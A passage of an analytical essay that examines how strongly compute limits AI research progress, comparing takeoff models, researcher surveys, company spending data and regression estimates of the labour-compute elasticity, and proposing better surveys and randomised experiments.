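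Davidson found this compelling and said it moved him further towards values above −0.2. Another commenter pointed out that compute had also become far cheaper relative to wages, so companies would have bought more of it per researcher even if the two inputs were complements. That is a fair point about spending, and it is why estimates of σ from company data use prices as well as quantities, but it doesn't make the implied figure for 2012 more believable.

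One way to rescue a low ρ is to change the input. Davidson suggests replacing compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, where each uses 1% as much compute as the largest training run:

N = 100 × total compute / compute of the largest training run

Training runs grew along with the stock of chips, and he guesses that N has fallen slightly over the past decade. Effective labour grew perhaps tenfold, after allowing for lower average quality and duplicated work. These changes are small enough that both inputs could have stayed useful even with ρ = −0.4.

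A forecaster who adopts this version has to specify what happens to the largest training run, and this choice affects the result more than a moderate change in ρ. If a company loses 90% of its chips and its training runs shrink in proportion, N doesn't change and the formula predicts no slowdown in research. If the relevant scale is still that of the best existing model, N falls tenfold.

Research may also face limits that have little to do with the amount of compute. Some experiments have to follow one another, and each takes a certain amount of time. Davidson sketches a formula for this case, with progress per week equal to log(1000 + L^0.5 × N^0.5). Extra effort adds to progress almost in proportion at first, then less and less. He doesn't find the formula convincing, partly because of the same objection about starting conditions: the constant has to be chosen so that the gains fade just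 beyond today's level.

### What three takeoff models use

Davidson developed the Full Takeoff Model in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, its core is three CES functions, one each for software research, hardware research, and the production of goods and services. The model splits research into tasks, and AI automates more of them as its effective compute rises. Tasks that AI can't yet do, and the need for equipment such as chips for experiments, limit how much this automation helps. Davidson chose values of ρ that make these bottlenecks much weaker in research than in the wider economy, because he thought a huge number of very fast, very capable minds could speed up research a great deal.

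Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's effects on the whole economy, doesn't separate labour from compute in research. In the notation used here, its equation for software is

g = θ × I^λ / S^β

I is total spending on software research, θ sets how productive that spending is, and λ sets how quickly its returns diminish. Another factor slows growth as software approaches its physical limits. Epoch AI chose total spending to avoid tracking human and AI labour separately. It suggests lowering λ to represent bottlenecks from human researchers.

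This is reasonable for a model of the whole economy, but it makes *GATE* a poor tool for studying compute bottlenecks. Its stock of chips goes to training and running AI systems, while software research draws on a separate flow of money. If a user removed 90% of the chips, the equation for software progress would give the same result unless spending on research also fell. *GATE*'s equations don't use experiment compute to calculate research inputs, although the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes *GATE* and the Full Takeoff Model together as if both did.

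The AI Futures model itself, released in December 2025, treats compute in more detail. It first calculates experiment throughput, X, which is roughly how much experimental work the company gets done:

X = [α(C^0.65)^ρ + (1 − α)(L^0.5)^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ ≈ −0.155

Here L is the combined coding labour of humans and AI. Research effort is throughput multiplied by research taste. The developers fitted the parameters largely to AI researchers' answers to hypothetical questions.

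The exponents inside the brackets represent diminishing returns to each input separately. Ten times as much compute counts as only 10^0.65, or about 4.5, times as much. A hundred times as many coders count as only ten times as many, because people working in parallel duplicate effort and have to coordinate. As a result, the compute elasticity cannot exceed 0.65, even with unlimited coding labour. A 90% cut in experiment compute can therefore slow research through this formula by a factor of at most 4.5, whereas in Davidson's version the factor approaches ten.

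The exponents also make extra labour much less valuable. Suppose today's compute elasticity is 0.4 and coding labour grows a thousandfold while the supply of chips stays fixed.

| Formula | Research output after the increase | Compute elasticity after the increase | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobb-Douglas | 63× | 0.40 | none |
| Plain CES, ρ = −0.155 | 25× | 0.66 | about 370× |
| AI Futures formula, ρ = −0.155 | 3.1× | 0.48 | 23× |

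The last two rows have the same ρ and the same starting elasticity but differ by a factor of eight, so comparing takeoff models by ρ alone is unreliable. METR likens the AI Futures treatment of labour and compute to Cobb-Douglas, and its ρ of −0.155 is close to the Cobb-Douglas value of 0. But in this example, doubling both coding labour and compute raises throughput by only about half, whereas the Cobb-Douglas formula above would double it.

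Research taste is outside the brackets, so the ceiling doesn't apply to it. If AI systems become twice as good at choosing and interpreting experiments, research effort doubles, however few chips the company has. The model can therefore produce a fast takeoff even though, as its developers note, further improvements in coding matter less and less once experiment compute is the bottleneck. Treating taste separately also partly addresses Davidson's complaint about estimates that count workers and ignore how clever they are.

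The model keeps ρ fixed throughout takeoff. Its developers acknowledge that a company with vast amounts of AI labour could move to research that needs less compute, and that the model leaves this out. Partly for this reason, one of them, Eli Lifland, expects a somewhat faster takeoff than his simulations show. A later variant, built to simulate large cuts in compute, changes how training adds to effective compute but keeps the same law for software progress.

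## Estimating the compute elasticity from surveys of researchers

Every formula for research effort requires a value for today's compute elasticity, ε, which can't be estimated from the historical record. The easiest alternative is to ask researchers how fast they would work with more or less compute. Dividing the logarithm of the change in speed by the logarithm of the change in compute converts their answers into values of ε from 0.07 to 0.70. At constant elasticity, a company that lost nine tenths of its experiment compute would keep 85% of its research speed if ε were 0.07 and 20% if it were 0.70.

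### The polls behind AI 2027

*AI 2027* is an April 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. A supplement to it, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), drew on two informal polls. The questions were how much faster "your overall research progress" would be with ten times as much compute, and how much slower it would be with 10% as much.

On Twitter, 185 people answered the question about more compute. About 26% expected to work less than 1.2 times as fast, 37% between 1.2 and 2 times as fast, and 37% more than twice as fast. The median answer is in the middle group, so ε is between 0.08 and 0.30. If the answers in that group were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the median would be about 1.7 times as fast, which gives an ε of 0.22.

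Kokotajlo and Lifland describe the middle group inconsistently. They put its upper limit at twice the present speed in the main text, but write "20-200% faster" in a footnote, which would mean up to three times. With the higher limit, the same calculation gives a median of 2.2 times and an ε of 0.34. The lower limit is more likely, because the top group starts at "more than twice as fast".

The other poll was of AI safety researchers on Slack, six of whom answered the question about more compute. Their median answer was 1.18 times the present speed, which implies an ε of 0.07. With a tenth of the compute, their median answer was 0.6 times the present speed, an ε of 0.22. Answers to this second question ranged from 0.2 (an ε of 0.70) to 1 (no slowdown).

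The answer of 1 came from someone who gave two figures, 1 for theoretical research and 0.5 for empirical research. Kokotajlo and Lifland counted these as separate answers. Without the theoretical figure, the median falls from 0.6 to 0.5 and ε rises from 0.22 to 0.30.

### From 60% to 40%, and then to 22%

Kokotajlo and Lifland thought that researchers at frontier companies depended on compute more than the people in either poll did. They therefore lowered the 60% to 40%, which raises ε from 0.22 to 0.40. The direction of this adjustment is reasonable, but its size is a guess. The adjustment accounts for almost half of the final elasticity.

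They also needed a figure for a thirtyfold reduction in compute, because they were imagining a company whose staff had been replaced by digital copies working 30 times as fast on the same chips. Each copy would have a thirtieth of the compute per hour of its own working time, and they estimated that in each of those hours research would progress at 22% of the original speed. Because the copies work 30 times as fast, the overall speedup is 30 times 0.22, or 6.6. They rounded this to seven and used it as one of the steps towards their multiplier of 25 for a superhuman AI researcher.

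The 22% is an arithmetic slip. Their formula is

0.4^(log 30 / log 10) = 0.26

so the speedup should be 7.7. A figure of 22% would require an ε of 0.445, not 0.40. The slip matters less than the choice of elasticity. At constant ε, the speedup is 30^(1−ε), the same as in the Cobb-Douglas formula when labour grows thirtyfold. The unadjusted Slack answer, with ε at 0.22, would give a speedup of 14.

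### The Gemini remark

A much higher estimate comes from a researcher on Gemini, Google DeepMind's family of models, who guessed that the programme would be "maybe five times faster with 10 times more compute", which implies an ε of 0.70. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes the remark without naming the speaker. It was very probably Sholto Douglas of Google DeepMind, because the article says that most of its analysis of AI research relies on a Dwarkesh Podcast interview with him and Trenton Bricken of Anthropic.

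Unlike the polls, the remark is about a whole frontier programme, as an estimate for a takeoff model should be. But it is one person's offhand guess, and it doesn't separate experiments from training runs. With ten times the compute, the Gemini team could also train much larger models. If the speaker counted that as going faster, 0.70 is too high for ε, which covers only experiment compute.

In a Cobb-Douglas formula with ε at 0.70, labour still has an exponent of 0.30, so ten times as much labour would double the pace of research. Inference Magazine therefore goes too far when it takes the remark to show that computing power constrains AI companies and the number of researchers doesn't.

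### Two later estimates

The AI Futures model uses a factor of about 2.5 for a tenfold change in experiment compute, based on interviews and surveys of AI researchers. This gives an ε of 0.40, the same as in *AI 2027*. The match is weak confirmation, since Kokotajlo and Lifland worked on both forecasts.

Thomas Kwa chose much higher values in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). He describes his parameters as educated guesses based on other forecasting models and asking around. His model is Cobb-Douglas, with exponents on labour and compute that add up to between 0.8 and 1. Labour's share of that total is between 0.12 and 0.35, so the compute exponent is between 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52 and 0.88 × 1 = 0.88.

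| Source | Who gave the figure | Change in compute | Research speed | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter poll | 185 people | ×10 | 1.2–2× | 0.08–0.30 |
| Slack poll | 6 safety researchers | ×10 | 1.18× | 0.07 |
| Slack poll | 5 answers, counted as 6 | ÷10 | 0.6× | 0.22 |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | their own judgement | ÷10 | 0.4× | 0.40 |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | extrapolation | ÷30 | 0.22× | 0.445 |
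| Gemini remark | 1 researcher | ×10 | 5× | 0.70 |
| AI Futures model | interviews and surveys | ×10 | about 2.5× | 0.40 |
| METR | educated guesses | ×10 | 3.3–7.6× | 0.52–0.88 |

The disagreement over labour's share barely changes METR's own forecast of when AI will automate 99% of AI research. Kwa explains that labour and compute both grow quickly in the model, so progress is fast whichever one matters more. The disagreement matters more when compute is fixed, because only labour can then drive research effort. With a labour exponent between about 0.10 and 0.35, ten times as much labour would speed up research by a factor of between 1.2 and 2.2.

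### Why the answers for more and less compute differ

Under a Cobb-Douglas formula, the two Slack questions should give the same elasticity. People who expect to work 1.18 times as fast with ten times the compute should expect to keep 85% of their speed with a tenth of it, but the median answer was 60%.

A CES formula with a negative ρ can explain this, because compute matters more the scarcer it is. With labour fixed at 1, the formula has two unknowns, and the two medians determine both:

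[10^ρ × α + (1 − α)]^(1/ρ) = 1.18
[0.1^ρ × α + (1 − α)]^(1/ρ) = 0.6

The solution is α ≈ 0.12 and ρ ≈ −0.58. With these values, unlimited compute would make the respondents only 1.26 times as fast, while unlimited labour would make them about 38 times as fast.

This ρ is well below the range of −0.2 to 0 that Davidson considers most likely, but answers from a handful of safety researchers aren't conclusive. If the theoretical answer to the second question is left out and the other median stays at 1.18, ρ falls from −0.58 to −0.77.

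The gap could also arise because respondents pictured a sudden change. A researcher who got ten times the chips tomorrow would have no experiments ready to run on them, and one who lost nine tenths of their chips would be partway through a project designed for the old supply. After a year of adjustment, extra compute would probably help more and lost compute would probably hurt less. Davidson raises the same distinction between the short run and the long run about economists' estimates. The gap is therefore some evidence against Cobb-Douglas over a few weeks, but much weaker evidence over several years.

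### Fitting the AI Futures model to the answers

One survey answer cannot determine all the parameters in the AI Futures formula for experiment throughput, so its developers also had to judge what would happen with unlimited inputs. They estimated that unlimited coding labour, with today's chips, could achieve at most 15 times the present pace.

With today's labour and compute both set to 1, that ceiling equals α^(1/ρ). With ρ at −0.155,

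α = 15^(−0.155) = 0.66

Allowing for the exponent of 0.65 on compute, today's elasticity is

ε = 0.65 × 0.66 = 0.43

For a tenfold cut in experiment compute,

X = [0.66 × 0.1^(0.65 × −0.155) + 0.34]^(1/−0.155) = 0.36

and research is about 2.8 times slower. Ten times more compute makes it 2.6 times faster, close to the developers' figure of 2.5.

They also estimate that a hundred times as many human coders would roughly double research effort, which provides a check on the weight of 0.66. With labour raised to the power 0.5, the formula gives 2.0, so this weight reproduces the effects they describe for both labour and compute. It applies only when both inputs start at 1. A modeller who enters raw numbers of chips and coders needs a different α to get the same curve.

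The fitted numbers also suggest where ρ came from. With today's coders and unlimited compute, the formula gives a speedup of (1 − α)^(1/ρ), which is almost exactly 1,000. Such a round number was probably an input. If the ceilings are 15 for unlimited labour and 1,000 for unlimited compute, the two weights must add up to 1:

15^ρ + 1000^ρ = 1

and the solution is ρ = −0.155. On this reading, ρ comes from two guesses about infinity, and the answers about tenfold changes affect mainly the exponent on compute.

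This would fit what Lifland told Kwa, that he rejected Cobb-Douglas because it implies that unlimited compute with fixed labour would produce unlimited progress. According to METR, Kwa doesn't find that so implausible. He thinks infinite compute might lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, and that the AI could then develop algorithms that would take humans billions of years at current compute levels. He also expects the ratio of labour to compute to change by a factor of only 10 to 100 over the period he models, too little for the choice of formula to matter much.

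The guess about unlimited compute has a modest effect on the elasticity. Changing it from 1,000 to 100 would lower ε from 0.43 to 0.38, and changing it to 10,000 would raise ε to 0.46. The guess about unlimited labour is more troublesome, because the developers' 90% interval runs from 2 to 201. With the other parameters held fixed, the results are:

| Speedup from unlimited coding labour | Weight α | ε today | Slowdown from a tenfold cut |
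|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 0.90 | 0.58 | 3.9× |
| 15× | 0.66 | 0.43 | 2.8× |
| 201× | 0.44 | 0.29 | 2.0× |

A guess about unlimited labour shouldn't determine what happens when a company loses some of its chips today, since researchers can judge that more directly. It is better to keep ε at the survey value and let ρ absorb the uncertainty. If M is the speedup from unlimited labour,

ρ = log(ε / 0.65) / log M

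With ε at 0.43, ρ is −0.60 when M is 2 and −0.08 when M is 201. The forecast for an immediate compute cut is about the same in both cases, and the uncertainty is, as it should be, about what happens after labour has grown enormously.

The AI Futures Project warns that only some of the parameter values in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) are based on data, and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Including experiment compute delayed the project's median date for a superhuman coder by about a year compared with its earlier timelines model, which counted only labour.

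### Asking about labour instead

Researchers can also estimate how much abundant labour would help if compute grew no faster than usual. Their answers are indirect evidence about compute, because if an enormous increase in labour would produce only a small speedup, something else must be limiting research.

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports structured interviews in which researchers imagined a company with AI workers who could do everything a human can do on a computer, 30 times as fast. The company had enough extra compute to run these workers without taking any from its usual supply.

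Kokotajlo and Lifland report estimates from five current or former employees of frontier companies, who imagined having 30 such copies of every colleague. The employees estimated that overall AI progress would be 1.5 to 20 times as fast as it is now, with a geometric mean of about 5. Since about half of current progress comes from larger training runs, which the copies wouldn't speed up, Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled the mean to get a tenfold speedup in software.

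Thirty copies at 30 times the speed amount to 900 times the labour. In a Cobb-Douglas formula, a tenfold speedup then implies

1 − ε = log 10 / log 900 = 0.34

so ε is 0.66. This treats 30 copies as being as useful as one copy working 30 times faster still, which is too generous. If copies count only as the square root of their number, as coders do in the AI Futures model, labour grows about 164-fold and ε falls to 0.55.

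Both values are higher than the 0.40 for tenfold changes in compute. A CES formula with a negative ρ predicts this, because the elasticity rises as labour becomes abundant. But the interview answers also depended heavily on the form of the question. When the same researchers estimated separate speedups for things like debugging, prioritising and running smaller experiments, the products of their estimates had a geometric mean of 14, almost three times their direct answer.

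### What distorts the answers

Most of these questions are about the respondent's own work, while a takeoff model needs the response of a whole company. The difference can be large. Suppose half of a company's researchers do theory and lose nothing when compute falls tenfold, while the other half run large experiments and fall to 20% of their speed. Their average answer is 60%, the same as the Slack median, with an ε of 0.22. If the experimenters account for 90% of software progress, however, the company keeps only

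0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28

of its speed, and ε is 0.55.

Managers could offset some of this loss by cancelling the least valuable experiments and protecting the best, which a researcher thinking only about one project wouldn't consider. Giving one team more compute also has a different effect from giving everyone more. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a company's best team would go about 1.5 times as fast if it had all the company's compute instead of a fifth, because the chips would sit idle while the team wrote code. That implies an ε of 0.25. With superhuman coders, they think the team could go five times as fast, which implies an ε of 1. The later AI Futures formula can't reproduce an ε of 1, since its elasticity never exceeds 0.65.

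Sample size is a serious problem for the Slack poll but not for the Twitter poll. The Twitter poll had 185 answers, so the 95% margin of error on the share who expected to more than double their speed is about 7 percentage points, and a second random sample of the same population would almost certainly put the median in the same group. But that population is people who saw a Twitter poll and chose to answer it, and more answers from them wouldn't show how frontier researchers differ.

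Extrapolation adds an error that can't be seen in the original answers. The CES curve fitted to the Slack medians and a constant elasticity of 0.22 both give 60% of the original research speed at a tenth of the compute. At a hundredth, the constant elasticity gives 36% and the CES curve gives 19%. Kokotajlo and Lifland were willing to extrapolate from tenfold to thirtyfold but thought a hundredfold was too far, although forecasts of severe compute restrictions need figures in that range.

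Kokotajlo and Lifland used their own judgement at several points. Besides lowering 60% to 40%, they considered whether to count the fact that AI workers don't sleep. Lifland would have raised the sevenfold speedup to about tenfold for this reason, while Kokotajlo preferred to leave it unchanged. Such adjustments may well improve a forecast, but readers who are told only that it is "based on a survey" will trust the result too much.

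Survey answers also go out of date as AI takes over more of the work. If all of OpenAI's agent work in August 2026 counted as coding labour, OpenAI would have about four times as much coding labour as it would without agents, but ε would rise only from 0.43 to 0.44 under the AI Futures formula. So the age of the answers is a minor problem for now compared with who answered and what they were asked to imagine.

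### A better questionnaire

A better survey would ask about the company's software progress and specify which compute changes. It could ask, "Suppose your company keeps its staff, its AI workers and its planned training runs, but loses 90% of the chips it uses for experiments. How much software progress would it make over the following year, compared with a year at its present chip supply?" The survey should then repeat the question for the first month, to separate the immediate disruption from the lasting loss.

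Surveys should ask respondents to estimate research speed, with a range, if compute rose or fell by factors of 3, 10, 30 and 100. Several points would show the shape of the curve, and nobody would have to extrapolate from a single answer. Numerical estimates are also better than categories such as "more than twice as fast", which could mean an ε of 0.31 or 0.90.

The survey should define progress by its value rather than by the amount of work done. METR (2026) makes this distinction in a survey of technical workers about their gains from AI. With AI, a researcher might quickly build an interactive dashboard that would otherwise have taken much longer, although the dashboard isn't important to the project. After a cut in compute, counting finished projects could understate the loss, because researchers might switch to projects that need less compute and finish just as many, but learn less.

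Asking researchers about increasing both inputs together would help modellers choose between formulas. If labour and experiment compute both grew tenfold, a Cobb-Douglas formula with exponents that add up to 1 would predict ten times the research effort. METR's exponents would predict between 6.3 and 10 times, and the AI Futures formula about 4 times. Researchers have some experience with this, because their companies have been increasing both inputs for years.

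Forethought's interviewers first asked about a significant AI project that the researcher had worked on for at least a month, and how much faster it would have gone. Starting with a specific project helps because the respondent can remember which experiments were slow and which delays had other causes. The interviewer could then ask about the whole company and have the respondent explain any large difference between the two answers.

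The most useful respondents would be people who divide chips among teams at frontier companies, since they know which experiments they turn down. The survey should record each person's role and how much compute their work uses, so modellers can weight the answers openly. It should also publish the individual answers, as Kokotajlo and Lifland did for the Slack poll, so readers can see how much the result depends on any one person.

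## Checking the elasticity against company data and experiments

Survey estimates of ε range from 0.07 to 0.70, and they depend on researchers imagining compute budgets they have never had. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, instead used AI companies' actual choices to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. Over the past decade, these companies chose between hiring more people and renting more chips as compute became much cheaper relative to wages.

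### How prices reveal σ

Suppose the price of compute halves relative to wages. A company that can easily use experiments in place of staff will buy far more compute per employee. A company that needs staff and chips in fixed proportions will buy the same amount per employee as before. If companies do their research at the lowest possible cost, the CES formula gives

log(C/L) = σ log(w/r) + constant

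Here C is research compute, L is the number of employees, w is the wage and r is the price of a unit of compute. When w/r doubles, compute per employee (C/L) hardly changes if σ is near 0, doubles if σ is 1, and rises sixfold if σ is 2.58.

Whitfill and Wu fitted this equation to data on DeepMind (2014–2024), OpenAI (2016–2024), Anthropic (2022–2024) and DeepSeek (2023–2024). They report 27 observations, each for one company in one year, although the periods they list add up to only 25 company-years. They gave each company its own constant, so lasting differences in productivity between companies don't affect the estimate.

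The headcounts come from PitchBook, a business database, and include everyone from researchers to sales staff. Financial statements provide wages for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018. For the other wages, Whitfill and Wu used sources such as job postings and salary websites. They based compute prices on cloud rental rates and guessed which chips each company used.

The data on research compute are the weakest, because the companies don't publish their figures. Whitfill and Wu estimated it by adding up the training compute of each company's known models and dividing by three, because the news site The Information had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company in every year.

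### Two estimates that disagree

This first version treats all research compute alike. A second version replaces C with the number of near-frontier experiments the company could run, as Davidson's proposed fix for a low ρ did. That number is proportional to C/T, where T is training compute, and the equation becomes

log(C/L) = σ log(w/r) + (1 − σ) log T + constant

The table gives both sets of estimates from the August 2025 version of the paper, with standard errors in brackets. The standard errors include Whitfill and Wu's uncertainty about their data, except in the last row.

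| Sample or method | σ, raw compute | σ, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.66) | −0.10 (0.42) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.63) | −0.77 (0.57) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.42) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.81) | −0.01 (0.42) |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 (0.12) | −0.13 (0.16) |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The main estimate of σ using raw compute has a 95% range of about 1.3 to 3.9. This makes labour and compute strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips would hardly matter once AI labour was plentiful. The main estimate using frontier experiments has a 95% range of about −0.9 to 0.7, which makes labour and compute strong complements. σ cannot be negative in the model, so this second range is effectively 0 to 0.7.

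Whitfill and Wu call the results of their other tests "qualitatively similar", but not every estimate in the raw-compute column is. The estimate that uses different compute prices is below 1, which implies that labour and compute are mild complements. The estimate that uses data from 2020 onwards is less than one standard error above 1, so it can't rule out Cobb-Douglas.

The two versions disagree because they put different prices on the same spending. Take a made-up company whose training runs and research compute grow fivefold a year, while its staff grows by a quarter and wages rise 1.7-fold relative to the price of compute. Compute per employee grows fourfold, so

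σ = log 4 / log 1.7 = 2.6

A near-frontier experiment, however, needs five times as much compute each year, so its price rises 2.9-fold relative to wages. The number of experiments per employee falls by a factor of only 1.25, and

σ = log 1.25 / log 2.9 = 0.21

In both cases, the company's compute bill grows 2.4 times as fast as its wage bill. If compute is getting cheaper, the company looks like it is switching to the cheaper input, but if experiments are getting more expensive, it looks like it is paying more because its staff can't work without them.

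Which price is right depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments, and the panel doesn't measure that. In an earlier online version, Whitfill and Wu said they would choose the frontier-experiments equation if they had to pick one. They argued that if the raw-compute equation were correct, adding training compute shouldn't have changed the coefficient on prices. They also conceded that if both equations are wrong, the extra variable could make the estimate worse. In the August 2025 version, they repeat the argument about the coefficient but don't choose an equation, and they note that the raw-compute equation has better data.

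The frontier version has a more basic weakness. Research compute is always a third of training compute in the data, so the number of frontier experiments never changes. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation, so the close fit (an R² of 0.98) is weak evidence that the equation is right. In effect, the regression estimates how headcount moved with prices after controlling for training compute. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong" if the one-third ratio changed over time.

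### Objections to the panel

Readers of the earlier version raised several objections. One calculated that the method puts OpenAI's research compute for 2023 and 2024 at about $30 million, although OpenAI reportedly spent at least $1 billion on it in 2024 alone. Whitfill and Wu replied that understating research compute by a constant factor changes the constant in the equation but not σ. The same is true if the factor varies in a way unrelated to prices.

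That reply is correct, but the condition is hard to meet. Prices moved in one direction for most of the decade, so any trend in the undercount would be correlated with them. If the made-up company's research compute per employee grew sixfold a year instead of fourfold, σ would be 3.4 instead of 2.6. The ratio itself may also be wrong, since Denain and Wu's later figures imply that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on its other research compute in 2024 as on final training runs, not a third as much.

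Another reader argued that companies may not be minimising costs in the way the equation assumes. The reader guessed that Anthropic's research would go 1.5 times as fast if it doubled its researchers, but only 1.18 times as fast if it doubled its chips. If so, Anthropic would minimise costs by spending about 2.4 times as much on researchers as on compute, but it spends more on compute.

One explanation is that companies can't hire as quickly as they would like, so staff numbers lag behind what current prices would justify. Whitfill and Wu agreed that fast hiring can be costly, that large buyers may get discounts on chips, and that both effects may have changed over time and biased the estimate of σ. They suggested including the previous year's staff in the equation, but none of the tests in the August 2025 version does this.

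They also agreed that σ may change. If it started above 1 and later fell below it, AI progress could accelerate for a while and then stall. The estimated σ is lower from 2020 onwards than over the whole period, which fits that pattern, but the standard errors are too large to show a real decline.

A further objection is that better algorithms can reduce the compute that experiments need, as well as improve models. If so, the effective price of compute has fallen faster than rental rates have. Whitfill and Wu accepted that this would make their raw-compute estimate wrong. If algorithms in the made-up company double in efficiency every eight months, or 2.8-fold a year, effective compute per employee grows 11.3-fold while wages rise 4.8-fold relative to the price of that compute, and σ falls from 2.6 to 1.5.

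A modeller has to adjust both the amount of compute and its price. Adjusting only the price would give an elasticity of log 4 / log 4.8, or 0.88, and wrongly make substitutes look like complements. The only change the paper describes for its 0.89 estimate is to how compute prices are calculated, so that estimate needs checking before anyone relies on it.

Finally, wages can rise because research has become more productive, in which case the wage isn't an independent cause of what companies buy. To deal with this, Whitfill and Wu used local wages for skilled workers as an instrument, a variable that should affect the compute-to-staff ratio only through relative prices. The results barely changed. But the instrument is only borderline strong in the frontier version, and it can't correct a faulty measure of research compute.

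### What the spending shares imply

Spending data can also provide an estimate of ε itself, and this takes one year's budget instead of a ten-year panel. Under Cobb-Douglas, a company that minimises its costs divides its research budget in proportion to the two exponents:

ε = compute spending / (compute spending + labour spending)

The Information reported that OpenAI spent about $1,000 million on research compute and $700 million on salaries in 2024, which gives

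ε = 1,000 / 1,700 = 0.59

At that elasticity, losing 90% of experiment compute makes research 3.9 times slower, against 2.5 times at the survey-based 0.40.

Cunningham and colleagues show that the calculation also works for formulas other than Cobb-Douglas. If doubling every input doubles research, compute's share of spending equals the elasticity at the company's present mix of inputs. The share can therefore also supply the weight α in a plain CES formula. Even if companies don't minimise costs perfectly, the share still reflects what they believe extra compute is worth.

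The answer depends heavily on which costs count. Whitfill and Wu assume that salary is 40% of an employee's total pay, so $700 million in salaries would imply $1.75 billion in total pay. The $1 billion for research compute may also be far too low. OpenAI reportedly spent another $3 billion on "training" that year, enough for about 50 models the size of GPT-4, so much of that money probably went to experiments. Denain and Wu's figures imply about $4.52 billion of R&D compute outside final training runs.

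| Compute counted | Labour counted | Implied ε |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 million | $1,750 million | 0.36 |
| $1,000 million | $700 million | 0.59 |
| $4,520 million | $1,750 million | 0.72 |
| $4,520 million | $700 million | 0.87 |

The third row seems the most defensible, since it counts most of the experiments and all of the pay, although it still includes staff who don't do research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of developing models goes to researchers, which would leave a share of roughly 0.67 for compute.

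If companies can't hire researchers as fast as they want, an extra researcher is worth more than their pay, and these shares overstate ε. A shortage of chips has the opposite effect. The shares also leave out spending on AI workers, because companies don't publish it.

A compute share of about 0.7 may be consistent with the survey value of about 0.4. In the AI Futures formula, today's elasticities are about 0.43 for compute and 0.17 for coding labour. A company that minimised its costs under that formula would spend 0.43/(0.43 + 0.17), or 72%, of its budget on compute. The two values may differ mainly because reading the share as an elasticity assumes that doubling all inputs doubles research, whereas the AI Futures elasticities add up to 0.60 instead of 1. The comparison is rough, since salaries also pay for research taste, which the AI Futures model counts separately.

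### Why Ho and Whitfill want experiments

The case for testing the elasticity directly comes from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a November 2025 essay in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* collection. They start from the returns to research, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once. Their inputs, as logarithmic growth rates per year, are 1.3 for compute, 0.85 for staff and 1.1 for software efficiency. For ε they use 0.67, the average of the simple share of 0.59 and a share of about 0.75 that counts only research staff but includes equity pay and more kinds of R&D spending. The returns are then

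1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 0.96

If compute is fixed, only labour can grow, and under Cobb-Douglas the returns to labour alone are 0.33 times as large, or about 0.32. Returns must exceed 1 for software progress to accelerate. Ho and Whitfill's other estimates, which use the number of published papers to measure research effort, have central values above 1, but multiplying these by 0.33 brings them all below 1 too.

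The size of this cut depends entirely on the elasticity. With ε at 0.40, returns would fall by a factor of 1.7 instead of three. The growth rate of software is also in doubt. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), also by Ho, argues that some earlier analyses underestimated software progress. Cunningham and colleagues give his new estimate as tenfold a year across all stages of training. That would raise the returns from 0.96 to 2.0, which would drop to 0.66 with compute fixed. But Ho's essay also points out that algorithms that need large scale add their own compute bottleneck.

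Ho and Whitfill therefore propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. They also propose testing how well algorithms found in small training runs work in large ones. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure σ. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both of them, now call Whitfill and Wu's 2025 findings "inconclusive". They say the ideal data would come from randomly assigning budgets of both labour and compute. As a much cheaper substitute, they suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

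Experiments on human teams would have to be large. Suppose the results of teams with equal budgets typically differ from the average by a factor of two. To estimate ε to within 0.1 by comparing teams on full budgets with teams on a tenth of that, a company would need about 70 teams in each group. Few companies could spare that many, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI workers instead.

### AI agents with different budgets

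Nobody appears to have published a randomised experiment of this kind in 2026, with either human researchers or AI agents. Several studies came close.

The closest experimental test is *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), which re-ran eight research tasks on eight Nvidia H100 chips instead of less powerful A6000s, three times each, using OpenAI's Codex agent. An AI reviewer's average score for the resulting papers fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26. The study concludes that the bottleneck is poor experimental design, not compute. But the two sets of runs had matched budgets, so the agents using H100s may not have had much more compute in total. The study also found that AI reviewers rate agents' papers more generously than people do.

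*AIRA_2* (2026) points the other way, saying that working on a single chip severely limits how many experiments an agent can complete. In its formula, performance rises with the logarithm of the number of chips multiplied by the logarithm of running time. Under this formula, the best way to use ten times as much compute is to run 3.2 times as many chips for 3.2 times as long.

Other studies let agents decide how much compute to use, and their results conflict. In *RSI Arena* (2026), ten agents each had up to 1,000 GPU-hours to train a model. The correlation between GPU-hours used and people's ratings of the models was −0.21, and the correlation with benchmark progress was almost exactly zero. Gemini 3.8 Flash used 19 GPU-hours and produced a better-rated model than two agents that each used about 1,000.

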